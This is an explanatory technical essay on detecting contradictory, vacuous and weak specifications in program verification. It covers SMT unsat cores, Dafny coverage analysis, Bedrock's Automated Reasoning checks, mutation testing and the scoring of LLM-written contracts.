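Many program verifiers pass such questions to an SMT solver, a program that tries to determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To prove a goal, the verifier gives the solver the assumptions and the opposite of the goal. If the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), there is no case in which the assumptions hold and the goal fails, which proves the goal. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the question whether the gateway blocks the request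 looks like this:

```lisp
(declare-const score Real)
(declare-const blocked Bool)

(assert (<= score 0.5))              ; scores never exceed 0.5
(assert (> score 0.8))               ; this request scores above 0.8
(assert (= blocked (> score 0.8)))   ; the gateway's rule

(assert (not blocked))               ; the opposite of the goal
(check-sat)                          ; unsat
```

The gateway therefore provably blocks the request. If we replace `(not blocked)` with `blocked`, to ask whether the gateway allows the request, the solver returns "unsat" again, so the gateway provably allows it too. Both queries are unsatisfiable because the assumptions require a number to be both at most 0.5 and above 0.8. In general, a proof of G from assumptions A shows that A ∧ ¬G is unsatisfiable. If A is already unsatisfiable, then so is A ∧ ¬G for every G.

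Few people would write these two assumptions on neighbouring lines. In a large project, one might be in a library function's contract and the other in a branch hundreds of lines away.

### Asking the verifier to prove "false"

The older way to find such contradictions is called smoke testing:

1. Choose some points in the program, such as the start of a procedure, the line after each call, and each branch.
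2. Insert the statement `assert false` at one of these points and run the verifier.
3. Treat success as an alarm. If the verifier can prove "false" there, it can prove anything there.
4. Remove the statement before testing the next point. Verifiers treat an assertion as true from then on, so leaving it in would make everything after it provable.

An alarm means either that the assumptions contradict each other or that the code at that point is dead because no run can reach it. If the verifier fails to prove "false", this is reassuring but not conclusive, since the solver may have stopped before finding a contradiction.

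Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function called `Find` has a contract but no code yet, as often happens midway through a project. It takes a list, a value x and two positions, `beg` and `end`. Its postcondition is that the list contains x at a position i strictly between `beg` and `end`. Another part of the program calls `Find` on the list [42, 43] with x = 47, `beg` = 0 and `end` = 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the postcondition cannot hold. Dafny therefore proves the next line, which asserts that the element at position i is 45, a value not in the list, and by default it gives no warning.

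The contract looks reasonable and can hold when the positions are further apart, so trying it on other arguments may not reveal the fault. An `assert false` after this call would reveal it. The contract also wrongly guarantees that x will be found, even in lists that don't contain it. If a programmer changed "strictly between" to "from `beg` to `end`", the contradiction would remain, since neither 42 nor 43 equals 47. The test is therefore worth repeating after each repair.

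### Finding out which facts a proof used

Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, extended Dafny with a method that gets more information from a single proof:

1. Give a label to every assumption, assertion and program statement. The verifier has already turned assignments into assumptions, so that `x := x + 1` becomes "the new x equals the old x plus 1".
2. Create a true-or-false variable v for each label. Replace an assumption P with v ⇒ P, and an assertion P with v ∧ P.
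3. Give the solver the separate, named fact that v is true for each label, and ask it for the proof as usual.
4. Ask the solver for an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the facts that suffices for its proof. An element counts as covered if its label is in the core, and as uncovered if not.

An assumption P becomes v ⇒ P, which is true whenever v is false, so the solver can use P only if it also uses the label v. An assertion P becomes v ∧ P, which is false whenever v is false, so the solver needs the label to prove it unless the other facts contradict each other. If a proved assertion's label is missing from the core, the facts in the core must therefore be contradictory, and the same proof would work for any other assertion in that place.

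Tomb and Joshi took their notion of coverage from model checking, where an element is covered if some change to it could make verification fail. Engineers can measure this by making the changes one at a time, which is called mutation testing, but a core gives an approximate answer from one proof. What an uncovered element indicates depends on its role in the program:

| Uncovered element | What it indicates |
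|---|---|
| Assertion or postcondition to be proved | The verifier proved it from contradictory assumptions |
| Assumption or precondition | The proof doesn't need it |
| Postcondition of a called procedure | This caller doesn't need it, though others may |
| Assignment or call | The specification doesn't constrain it, or no run reaches it |

For the `Find` example, Dafny now warns that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions". It gives the same warning about its automatic check that `i` is a valid position. Both proofs still count as verified, so a reader who sees only the final line, "2 verified, 0 errors", would miss the problem.

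Tomb and Joshi's other example is a binary search, which looks for a value k in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where k could be. The method has a precondition that the list is sorted, but no postcondition. Dafny therefore proves only the properties it checks for every program, including that the search never reads outside the list. That doesn't depend on the order of the elements, so Dafny reports the precondition as unnecessary. The coverage results also show that nothing constrains the return statements, so the method would still pass if it returned 7 every time.

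Deleting the precondition would silence the warning but would usually be the wrong repair. The programmer probably wanted a guarantee that the method returns k's position, or −1 if k is absent. Dafny can prove that −1 means "absent" only with the precondition that the list is sorted, because the search relies on that order to skip parts of the list. Here, the unnecessary assumption suggests that a postcondition is missing.

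### The Amazon evaluation

Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four bodies of Dafny code with 22,792 proof goals in total. They were Amazon's encryption toolkit, its library for managing cryptographic keys, a non-public project and Dafny's standard library. Coverage analysis produced 707 warnings, and the published categories account for 705 of them:

| Cause of the warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary preconditions and assumptions | 270 |
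| Unnecessary intermediate assertions | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| Explicit `assume false` | 17 |
| Runtime tests of facts already proved | 9 |
| Dead program code | 2 |

The 69 warnings about background axioms are the most serious. Dafny adds these axioms to programs automatically, and some axioms about newly created objects were inconsistent. They were part of the trusted base, so users could have written correct contracts and still received vacuous proofs. Dafny's developers have since fixed the problem.

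Programmers write `assume false` to skip a difficult proof. This statement makes everything after it on the same path provable, so anyone judging a verification claim should search the code for it. Intentional proofs by contradiction are harmless, and Dafny lets programmers mark them to silence its warning about contradictory assumptions.

Tomb and Joshi could compare the two methods only on the non-public project, because smoke tests failed on much of the other code. These tests run in Boogie, the simpler language into which Dafny translates programs for verification. On the non-public project, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and coverage analysis produced 78. Smoke testing also took about 30% more time and three and a half times as much solver work. The researchers couldn't classify the smoke-test warnings because there were too many and they referred to Boogie code. Other tools,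 such as Why3 and Frama-C, have their own smoke tests, which may perform better.

Coverage analysis increased the average time per query by 20–73%, depending on the project, but a few very hard queries caused most of the increase, and the median changed by only −4% to 6%. It also raised the number of failed proofs across the four projects from 6 to 28. When Tomb and Joshi randomly varied the names and order of declarations in two of the projects, coverage analysis raised the number of failures over five rounds from 31 to 127. It therefore seems sensible to run coverage analysis as a separate audit and leave ordinary verification unchanged.

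Warnings about unnecessary assertions can mislead. A solver sometimes needs an assertion as a hint about which general rule to apply, even though the goal follows logically without it. Dafny reports such an assertion as unnecessary, but the proof fails if the programmer deletes it.

### Contradictions that the core can miss

Solvers don't normally return the smallest possible core, so a core may include the label of an assertion that the proof didn't need. When that happens, Dafny gives no warning about a contradiction. Tomb and Joshi say they have not seen this cause trouble in practice, but they have not measured how often it happens.

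Even a minimal core can fail to reveal a contradiction, because one proof may have several minimal cores. In the gateway example, LOW is the assumption "at most 0.5", HIGH is the assumption "above 0.8", RULE is the gateway's rule, and GOAL is the assertion to be proved.

| Goal | Possible minimal core | What the core suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks the request | LOW, HIGH | The assumptions contradict each other |
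| The gateway blocks the request | HIGH, RULE, GOAL | LOW is unnecessary |
| The gateway allows the request | LOW, HIGH | The assumptions contradict each other |
| The gateway allows the request | LOW, RULE, GOAL | HIGH is unnecessary |
| `false` | LOW, HIGH | The assumptions contradict each other |

A solver could thus prove that the gateway blocks the request because its score is above 0.8, and also that the gateway allows it because no score exceeds 0.5. Each proof looks normal and leaves out one of the two assumptions. The only sign of trouble would be a mild warning that the omitted assumption is unnecessary. With `false` as the goal, every core must contain both LOW and HIGH. Adding an `assert false` next to each of a few important claims is therefore worth the extra run, even if the developer also uses coverage analysis.

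### Requirements that disable one another

The gateway assumptions "scores never exceed 0.5" and "block every request that scores above 0.8" can both be true, but only because the blocking rule never applies. An `assert false` placed after these two rules would not reveal this problem. To detect it, the tester has to first assume that a request scores above 0.8 and then try to prove `false`.

*Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) studies this problem in written requirements, before there is any system to check. In one example, a driver-assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds once someone has held a button for more than 5 seconds. A second requirement is that nobody ever holds the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can meet both, but the first requirement never has any effect on the assistance function. Post and colleagues call a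 requirement vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one. Here, the simpler one is "nobody ever holds the button for more than 5 seconds".

Their algorithm turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks, which tracks how close a run has come to breaking the requirement. It runs all the automata in parallel and looks for a run that reaches the last stage before a violation. For the button, this would be a run in which someone has held it for over 5 seconds and the assistance function is still off, but no more than another 10 seconds have passed. If no run gets that far, the requirement is vacuous.

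Post and colleagues tried this on 258 requirements for ten software components at the car-parts maker Bosch. Engineers had already reviewed all of them by hand. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one was too large for the tool, and one contained an error. One of its requirements covered the case where the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver is braking. Another gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", which the team had formalised as excluding 0 and 100. The pedal could therefore never be at 0, so the first requirement never applied.

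The two requirements were more than 60 entries apart, which helps explain why the reviewers missed the conflict. Once the tool had flagged it, finding and fixing it took about half an hour. One error in ten components suggests that careful review removes most such conflicts, though the sample is small. The number of requirements alone doesn't determine whether the algorithm can analyze a component. It ran out of memory on one with 10 requirements but handled the faulty one, which had 81.

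Language models can now translate requirements into logic, but they may misread an ambiguous phrase just as the Bosch team did. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, in which a language model translates requirements into SMT-LIB and a solver audits the whole set. One example is an alarm that must sound when a patient has received more than 400 mL of fluid during a bolus, a dose given all at once. VERIMED first checks whether each requirement's formal version is stable, because a model may otherwise pick one of several readings without flagging it. This check would suit a phrase like "between 0 and 100".

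### Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that applies similar logic to chatbot answers. The tool is part of Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy, and language models translate it into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, usually the facts in the question, and claims, usually the content of the answer. A solver then compares both with the rules.

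*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines seven possible findings. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claims, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about the translation |
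| No translations | The policy has no variables for what the text describes |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the claims must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the claims must be true |
| Satisfiable | The claims may be true or false |

The system tests for "impossible" before "invalid" and "valid". If the premises contradict the rules, then M ∧ P implies everything, and any answer would meet the conditions for both "valid" and "invalid". Without the "impossible" category, the result would depend on which condition the software tested first, and the customer might receive a proof that a wrong answer was correct.

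An and colleagues give an example from an airline's policy. The airline denies a passenger boarding, the flight operates without them, and the chatbot says that they can have a refund. One rule denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another grants them to anyone denied boarding. The solver returns "impossible" and lists the two rules. The chatbot's answer was right, but the automatic translation had missed that denied boarding, which the document mentions in a later section, is an exception to the general rule.

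The "impossible" finding appears only when the facts in a question trigger the conflict between rules. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy in which full-time employees are eligible for leave and employees with six months' service or less are not. If a full-time employee mentions having three months' service, the finding is "impossible". If the employee says only "I work full-time", the solver should label the answer "you are eligible" valid, because the two rules together imply that every full-time employee has more than six months' service. A separate quality report flags conflicting rules when the customer builds the policy, so it is worth reading before relying on a "valid" finding.

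A similar safeguard applies to translation. In An and colleagues' default setting, three language models translate each exchange and all three must agree. One translation counts as support for another only if it implies "if P then C" without contradicting P. Otherwise, a translation that made P impossible would count as support whatever C was.

### The logic warning

Findings can also carry a logic warning, which depends only on the translated statements, not the policy. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningLogicWarning*, it identifies premises or claims that are always true or always false. For example, if a chatbot answers "either you are eligible or you are not", the claim is true under any policy, so the finding should be "valid" with an `ALWAYS_TRUE` warning. If a customer writes "I work full-time and I don't work full-time", the premises are always false, which indicates that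 the fault is in the question, not the rules.

The warning is a separate field of the finding, so software that reads only the word "valid" will miss it. The warning also doesn't cover claims that are trivial because of the policy. Suppose a policy for the gateway requires every score to be between 0 and 1. An answer that repeats claim A would then be valid, with no warning, because a score of 7 is logically possible until the policy excludes it.

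A "valid" finding applies only to what the system translated. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the finding may be "valid". The system will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, so customers should check that list too.

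Bedrock's checks only report their findings, and the customer's software determines how to respond. AWS Greenlight uses automated reasoning to block an agent's actions when they violate company policy (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2 December 2026). Conflicting rules need particular care in such a product because they can be used to prove that an action is both permitted and forbidden.

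### What the 99% figure means

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) launched the checks with the figure in its title, but does not define "accuracy" or name a dataset. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The closest published result is An and colleagues' figure of 99.4% for what they call soundness:

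soundness = 1 − (wrong answers labelled "valid") / (all answers checked).

They checked 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 decisions. In 10 of these (0.6%), the system labelled an invalid answer valid. But it recognised only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers as valid (14.9%). Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right, which is accuracy in the usual sense. So if the advertised figure refers to soundness, "detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of it.

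A checker that never labelled anything valid would have a soundness of 100%. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a checker that approved all of them would have a soundness of 99%. In this test, 94.4% of approved answers were correct, which is lower than the 99% soundness figure.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention and report the other figures beside it. They argue that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than an unnecessary referral to a human, and that chatbots can use the findings to improve their answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system labelled valid from 9% to 46%. Because the same system assigned those labels, the increase does not show that all the new approvals were right.

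Better rules also help. After people spent several hours correcting the airline's refund policy, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and no wrong answers, down from 2. The test was small, and only about a third of its questions were new to the people who made the corrections.

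## Measuring what a specification rules out

A claim can pass the vacuity check, rest on consistent assumptions and still permit almost anything. Engineers can measure how much it constrains a system by counting the behaviours it excludes. If there are too many to count, they can introduce deliberate faults and see how many make the verification fail.

### Counting excluded behaviours

The gateway has 16 combinations of action, label and outcome, so we can count what each claim excludes:

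| Claim | Combinations excluded | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the score lies between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B: every action is one of the four | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| D: a high-risk send is never allowed | 1 | 6.25% | 0.09 |
| C: a high-risk request is never allowed | 4 | 25% | 0.42 |
| E: every request is labelled low risk | 8 | 50% | 1 |

If an interface permits N behaviours and a property excludes n of them, the property's strength is n/N as a share, or log<sub>2</sub>(N / (N − n)) in bits. Excluding half of the behaviours gives 1 bit, and excluding half of the remainder gives another.

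Bits are the better unit for systems that handle many requests. Over 100 requests, claim D excludes every sequence with at least one allowed high-risk send, which is 99.8% of all possible sequences. A developer could quote that percentage without having improved anything, because it rises with the number of requests. Claim D's strength is 0.093 bits per request, however long the run.

Both numbers depend on how we list the behaviours. If the developer splits `send` into email, post and upload, there are 24 combinations and claim D excludes 3 of them, so its share doubles to 12.5%. Claim A gets 0 only because the table leaves out the score. If we listed every value a 64-bit floating-point variable can hold and counted them equally, claim A would exclude about three quarters of them, which is 2 bits, twice as much as claim E.

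We could instead weight behaviours by how often we expect them. Suppose one request in a thousand is a high-risk send, and a gateway without the rule would allow half of these. Claim D then excludes one behaviour in 2,000, so its strength is close to zero, even though preventing rare disasters may be the main reason to have a gateway.

Logical implication ranks claims without weights. Claim E excludes everything that claim C excludes, and C excludes everything that claim D excludes, so no choice of weights can make E the weakest of the three. Yet E protects nobody, because a scorer that labels everything low risk lets every request through. The claim "a high-risk request is never blocked" would be alarming if true, and it excludes four combinations, as many as C does. A reader therefore has to check which behaviours a claim excludes as well as how many.

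### Introducing faults into the system

Real systems have too many behaviours to list, so engineers work with a sample of faults. They make mutants, copies of the system with one deliberate change each, and check each one against the specification. If a mutant passes, the specification permits that change.

Hoskote and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind for model checking in 1999. They flip the value of one output in one state of the model and run the model checker again. A state counts as covered if flipping some output there makes the specification false.

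The working gateway has eight cases, one for each pair of action and label. If we reverse the gateway's decision in one case at a time, claim C fails for the four high-risk cases, claim D fails only for the high-risk send, and claim B never fails. Claim C still holds for the other four altered gateways, each of which blocks a harmless kind of request.

We can also flip the label and leave the decision alone. An allowed low-risk read then becomes an allowed high-risk read, which violates claim C. The same happens in the other three low-risk cases, so claim C covers all eight cases. But claim C still can't reveal a faulty scorer. If the fault is in the scorer's code, the gateway receives the wrong label and acts on it, and claim C holds, as the havoc test showed. A developer who reports a coverage figure should therefore state what the mutants changed.

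Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi address another gap in the method in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003). Some of the most natural mutants delete part of a system, such as one branch of an "if" statement, and these always pass because removing behaviours never breaks a property. Chockler and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether each passing mutant now passes vacuously. If we delete the high-risk cases from the gateway, claim C still holds, but only because its condition never arises, so the high-risk cases did matter to the claim. They call the first test falsity coverage and the second vacuity coverage, and they warn that no single coverage measure is absolute.

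In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman describe coverage and vacuity as mirror images. When a system M satisfies a property P, written B(M) ⊆ P, a coverage check changes M and keeps P, while a vacuity check changes P and keeps M. In both checks, a result that is still "true" is a warning. Ball and Kupferman consider a mechanical check worth having because the designer of a system often writes its specification too, and so has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification.

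Specifications often do badly on such tests. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, found that the specifications in two case studies ruled out only 40% and 60% of random mutants. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny code and ran it on 794 programs. They examined some of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

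A surviving mutant can be a serious bug. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet's code ensures that each request takes effect only once, but its specification did not require this. When the researchers disabled the code that discards repeated requests, the system still passed verification.

Mutation needs a new verification run for every mutant, so it costs much more than the unsatisfiable cores that Tomb and Joshi use.

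### Introducing changes into the specification

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, mutated specifications instead of programs. They start with a program that has passed verification and make one small change to its specification, such as replacing ≤ with <. The tool then does three things:

1. It discards the mutant if the original specification implies it, since the program is then certain to satisfy it.
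2. It discards the mutant if the change makes it vacuous.
3. It runs the full proof again with the mutated specification.

If the proof still succeeds, the program satisfies a requirement that excludes something the original allowed. For example, replacing `send` with `high` in claim D gives "high and high → blocked", which is claim C, and the gateway satisfies it. A person then has to decide whether the difference between the two specifications is intentional.

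Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for mutating the specification instead of the code. Specifications are shorter, so there are fewer mutants to check. They are also logical formulas, so a solver can often determine which of two specifications is stronger and discard uninformative mutants, which is not generally possible with code.

The tool also includes a simple check that runs no proofs. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition mentions the input or if none constrains the output, and a medium-severity flag if the postconditions constrain only part of the output. The faulty sorting contract that an empty list satisfies would get a high-severity flag because it requires the output to be in order but never mentions the input.

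Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, and this simple check led them to five. Two were in Amazon's encryption toolkit for Dafny, where the contracts for encrypting and decrypting were so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for every input and still pass verification. The toolkit's actual code appeared to be correct, but a later change could have broken it without any proof failing.

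Surviving mutants are only hints, because a program may legitimately do more than its specification requires. The method can also miss a bug if the program and the specification contain the same mistake.

### What a single score leaves out

Some benchmarks reduce mutation testing to one number. FormalBench, a collection of Java methods for testing how well language models write contracts, reports a completeness rate, which is the share of a method's mutants that fail verification against the contract.

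Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) show the limits of this score in *Spec-Harness* with a short Java method, `changeCase`, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for it with a precondition that accepts only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order. The postcondition requires the method to return some upper-case letter when given a lower-case one.

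The verifier, OpenJML, accepts this contract despite two faults. The postcondition is too weak, because it lets the method turn "a" into "Q" and puts no limit on the result for "A". The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly, so the contract guarantees nothing about them.

FormalBench's method produces 33 mutants of `changeCase`, with these results:

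| Contract | Mutants that fail verification | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (the postcondition is "true") | 3 | 0.09 |
| Written by the language model | 12 | 0.36 |
| The same without its precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact result for every character | 31 | 0.94 |

The empty contract excludes nothing, so it should score 0. It gets 0.09 because OpenJML also checks the code itself for certain errors, and in three mutants it cannot prove that a value stays within range. Verification therefore fails, and these failures are counted in the completeness rate as successes for the contract. The increase from 0.36 to 0.39 has the same cause, so removing the faulty precondition brought no real gain in the score.

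The exact contract can't reach 1 because two of the mutants behave the same as the original method. For example, `changeCase` sets its result to a space and then overwrites it in every branch, so a mutant with a different initial character would return the same results. A correct contract has to accept such equivalent mutants. No general procedure can identify all of them, so a developer who sees a score of 0.94 usually can't tell whether the contract is exact or has a gap.

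Counting excluded outputs would also make this contract look stronger than it is. A Java character has 65,536 possible values, and for the input "a" the contract allows only the 26 capitals. It therefore excludes 99.96% of possible outputs but accepts the errors a programmer is most likely to make, such as returning the next letter of the alphabet.

### Four scores for a contract

The `changeCase` contract's postcondition excludes too little, and its precondition excludes too much. Misu and colleagues therefore score preconditions and postconditions separately, and distinguish correctness (accepting what is right) from completeness (rejecting what is wrong).

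| Score | What it measures | The `changeCase` contract |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Share of right outputs accepted | Accepts them all |
| Postcondition completeness | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Accepts "Q" for "a" and anything for "A" |
| Precondition correctness | Share of valid inputs accepted | Rejects "+" |
| Precondition completeness | Share of invalid inputs rejected | Undefined, since no character makes the method fail |

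Scoring a specification on both correctness and completeness is hard to game. The postcondition "true" gets a perfect score for correctness but 0 for completeness, and a precondition that rejects every input gets the reverse.

To calculate the scores, the tool replaces the method's body with a short stub that fixes one input and one output. It takes five correct input-output pairs for each method from runs of a trusted implementation, then slightly changes each correct output to create up to five wrong ones. For each pair, correct or wrong, the verifier tries to prove that the contract accepts it and, separately, that the contract rejects it. Because the stub doesn't contain the method's code, an error in that code can't produce a false success.

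Misu and colleagues applied this to 14,936 contracts that OpenJML had verified. Six language models and two older tools, Houdini and Daikon, had produced them for 782 Java methods. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and more than half of those had no annotations at all. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. Both groups scored 0 on everything.

The tool could score all but two of the contracts. Overall, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and only 35.6% did both. Another 18.9% accepted every right output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

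Houdini's results show why preconditions need their own score. Houdini generates many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions are true, so it never disproves them, and contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest verification rate on both benchmarks, 94.2% and 66.9%. But in 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, and hardly any of its contracts passed both postcondition thresholds.

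Daikon infers conditions from recorded runs. For a method that returns the absolute value of a number, a typical postcondition covered only three inputs from those runs and required the result to be one of the three recorded outputs. The postcondition is true, but it leaves the result unconstrained for nearly all inputs.

The overall figures depend heavily on the prompts used to obtain the contracts. With two families of prompts, about a third of the verified contracts had no postcondition, while with FormalBench's prompts only 2.6% had none. Most of the models were also old, but the gap between verified and adequate contracts persists with newer ones. When Misu and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol on 120 FormalBench methods, it produced verified contracts for 74% of the methods, but contracts that also passed both postcondition thresholds for only 25%.

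The scores are approximate too. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the contracts without knowing their scores, and their overall judgement agreed with the two-threshold test in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which the two postcondition scores don't measure directly. On the 55 contracts that had a completeness rate, that rate correlated more strongly with the students' completeness ratings than the new score did (0.72 against 0.45). The rate may therefore rank contracts well, even though only 27% of the failures it counted came from a postcondition rejecting a mutant and another 32% were timeouts.

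### Comparing a specification with a reference or with tests

If somebody has already written a good specification, a solver can compare a new one with it. A contract is at least as strong as the reference if its precondition accepts every input that the reference accepts and its postcondition implies the reference's postcondition. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 107 verified pairs of preconditions and postconditions that an existing tool had written with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Of these, 37 (34.6%) were weaker than the human-written reference, and 29 (27.1%) were undetermined, for instance because both the precondition and the postcondition were weaker.

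One of the generated postconditions required a whole number to lie between the smallest and largest values its type can hold. This is claim A again, in a Java program. Comparing it with a reference exposes this immediately, since the postcondition implies nothing about the result beyond what the type already guarantees. But the method needs a trusted reference for every program, and a developer who has one may not need the new specification.

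Tests are easier to write. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, proposed using a verifier to test specifications on particular inputs and outputs, which also works for specifications that a computer can't execute. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, did something similar with ordinary test assertions in Dafny. When a test calls a method, Dafny checks the test using only the method's contract, not its body. A test can therefore fail even when the code is correct, either because the contract is too weak to imply the right answer or because the solver needs a hint.

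One example is a method that searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conditions for results of −1 and for results of 0 or more, but left other negative numbers unconstrained. The code passed verification. A test that searched [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and expected position 1 failed, because the conditions also allowed a result of −7.

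In another attempt, the contract required the position of the first match, although the request allowed any match. Ordinary tests pass, so Faria and colleagues add tests that should fail. The number 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3 of the list, and either position is a valid result, so Dafny should not be able to prove that a search for 3 returns 0. If it does, the contract is too strong. Of 110 programs, four had a postcondition that was too strong or a precondition that was too weak, and the tests that should fail exposed all four.

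### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

Silva and colleagues classify a contract by how many outputs it allows for each input, which requires neither references nor tests. They call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. It is vacuous if there are no valid inputs, and infeasible if some valid input has no allowed output.

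A contract might require the gateway to block every request that scores above 0.8. This contract is weak because it lets the gateway either allow or block a request that scores 0.3. A strong contract determines the output for every request, as "block exactly those requests that score above 0.8" does. But a strong contract can require the wrong outputs. "Block exactly those requests that score 0.8 or less" is just as strong, and it would let only the riskiest requests through.

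A weak contract can still be correct. The correct contract for the search method is weak by this definition because it allows two answers for the number 3, while the contract that wrongly required the first match is strong.

DafnyCert produces evidence that anyone can recheck. To prove a contract strong, it writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. The proof can rely only on the contract, so it succeeds only if the contract allows a single result for each input. To prove a contract weak, DafnyCert looks for a mutant that satisfies the same contract and an input on which the mutant and the original return different results.

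One Dafny method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be 0 or more. DafnyCert replaced the method's whole body with an instruction to return 0, and Dafny verified this mutant. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

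Silva and colleagues now have such evidence for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, of which 3,323 have weak contracts and 587 have strong ones. The benchmarks' own labels differ from these results in 16.3% of cases, partly because the older labels concern whether a contract matches a plain-language description. But where a task has only one right answer, a weak contract can't capture it. Labels from people who have read a contract are useful but fallible. In one benchmark, human annotators labelled 218 methods, and 19 contracts they marked strong turned out to be weak.

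### Specifications that copy a bug

All measures that compare a contract with mutants of the code treat the code as correct. If the code is wrong and the contract describes exactly what the code does, most mutants will violate the contract, so the score will be high and DafnyCert would rate the contract as strong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this problem with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, of which 903 were wrong. They gave language models the task description and the code, without revealing whether the code was correct, and asked for a specification. For a wrong program, a good specification should make verification fail. Wang and colleagues put the results for wrong programs into five classes:

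| Class | Verification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | The specification matches the task and exposes the bug |
| Wrong | fails | The specification doesn't match the task |
| Weak | passes | The specification is too loose to expose the bug |
| Misled | passes | The specification follows the faulty code |
| Other | either | The tests can't settle the matter |

They assign the classes automatically by running up to 40 tests per program and recording which results the specification accepts. For example, a specification that accepts mostly wrong results is loose, while one that passes verification but rejects correct results probably copies the code's faulty behaviour. On a sample of 150, the classes agreed moderately well with human judgement, and better when the "other" cases were left out.

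Across three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Of these, 111 were misled and 74 were weak. Checking only for weakness would therefore miss the more common fault, so someone also has to compare the specification with the original requirement.

When the wrong programs failed verification, that was poor evidence that the specification was good. GPT-5.5 wrote 694 valid specifications that the wrong programs failed, but only 235 were classed as correct. Another 156 didn't match the task, and the tests were inconclusive for the other 303.

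### What a failed proof shows

Any measure of a specification that counts a verifier's failed proofs may reflect the solver's limits rather than the specification. A successful proof establishes its conclusion, but an attempt may fail because the statement is false, the solver ran out of time, or the solver needed a hint.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote and reviewed specifications for 164 programming problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Six language models then tried to prove that these specifications accept known correct results. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed the proofs for every test case on only 30.5% of the problems. Most of the failures probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs, since the specifications had been carefully reviewed. Newer models would do better,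 but a failed proof would still leave it unclear whether the specification is wrong or the proof is too hard for the model.

Yang and colleagues respond by treating only successful proofs as evidence. They reject a specification as too permissive if a model proves that it accepts a known wrong result. Otherwise, the specification passes that stage. This rule never rejects a good specification, though it can easily approve a bad one. In their experiment, the stage removed none of the specifications that reached it, for any of the six models. They take this to suggest that specifications which accept all the right results are usually precise, but it could also mean that the model failed to recognise or prove some bad cases.

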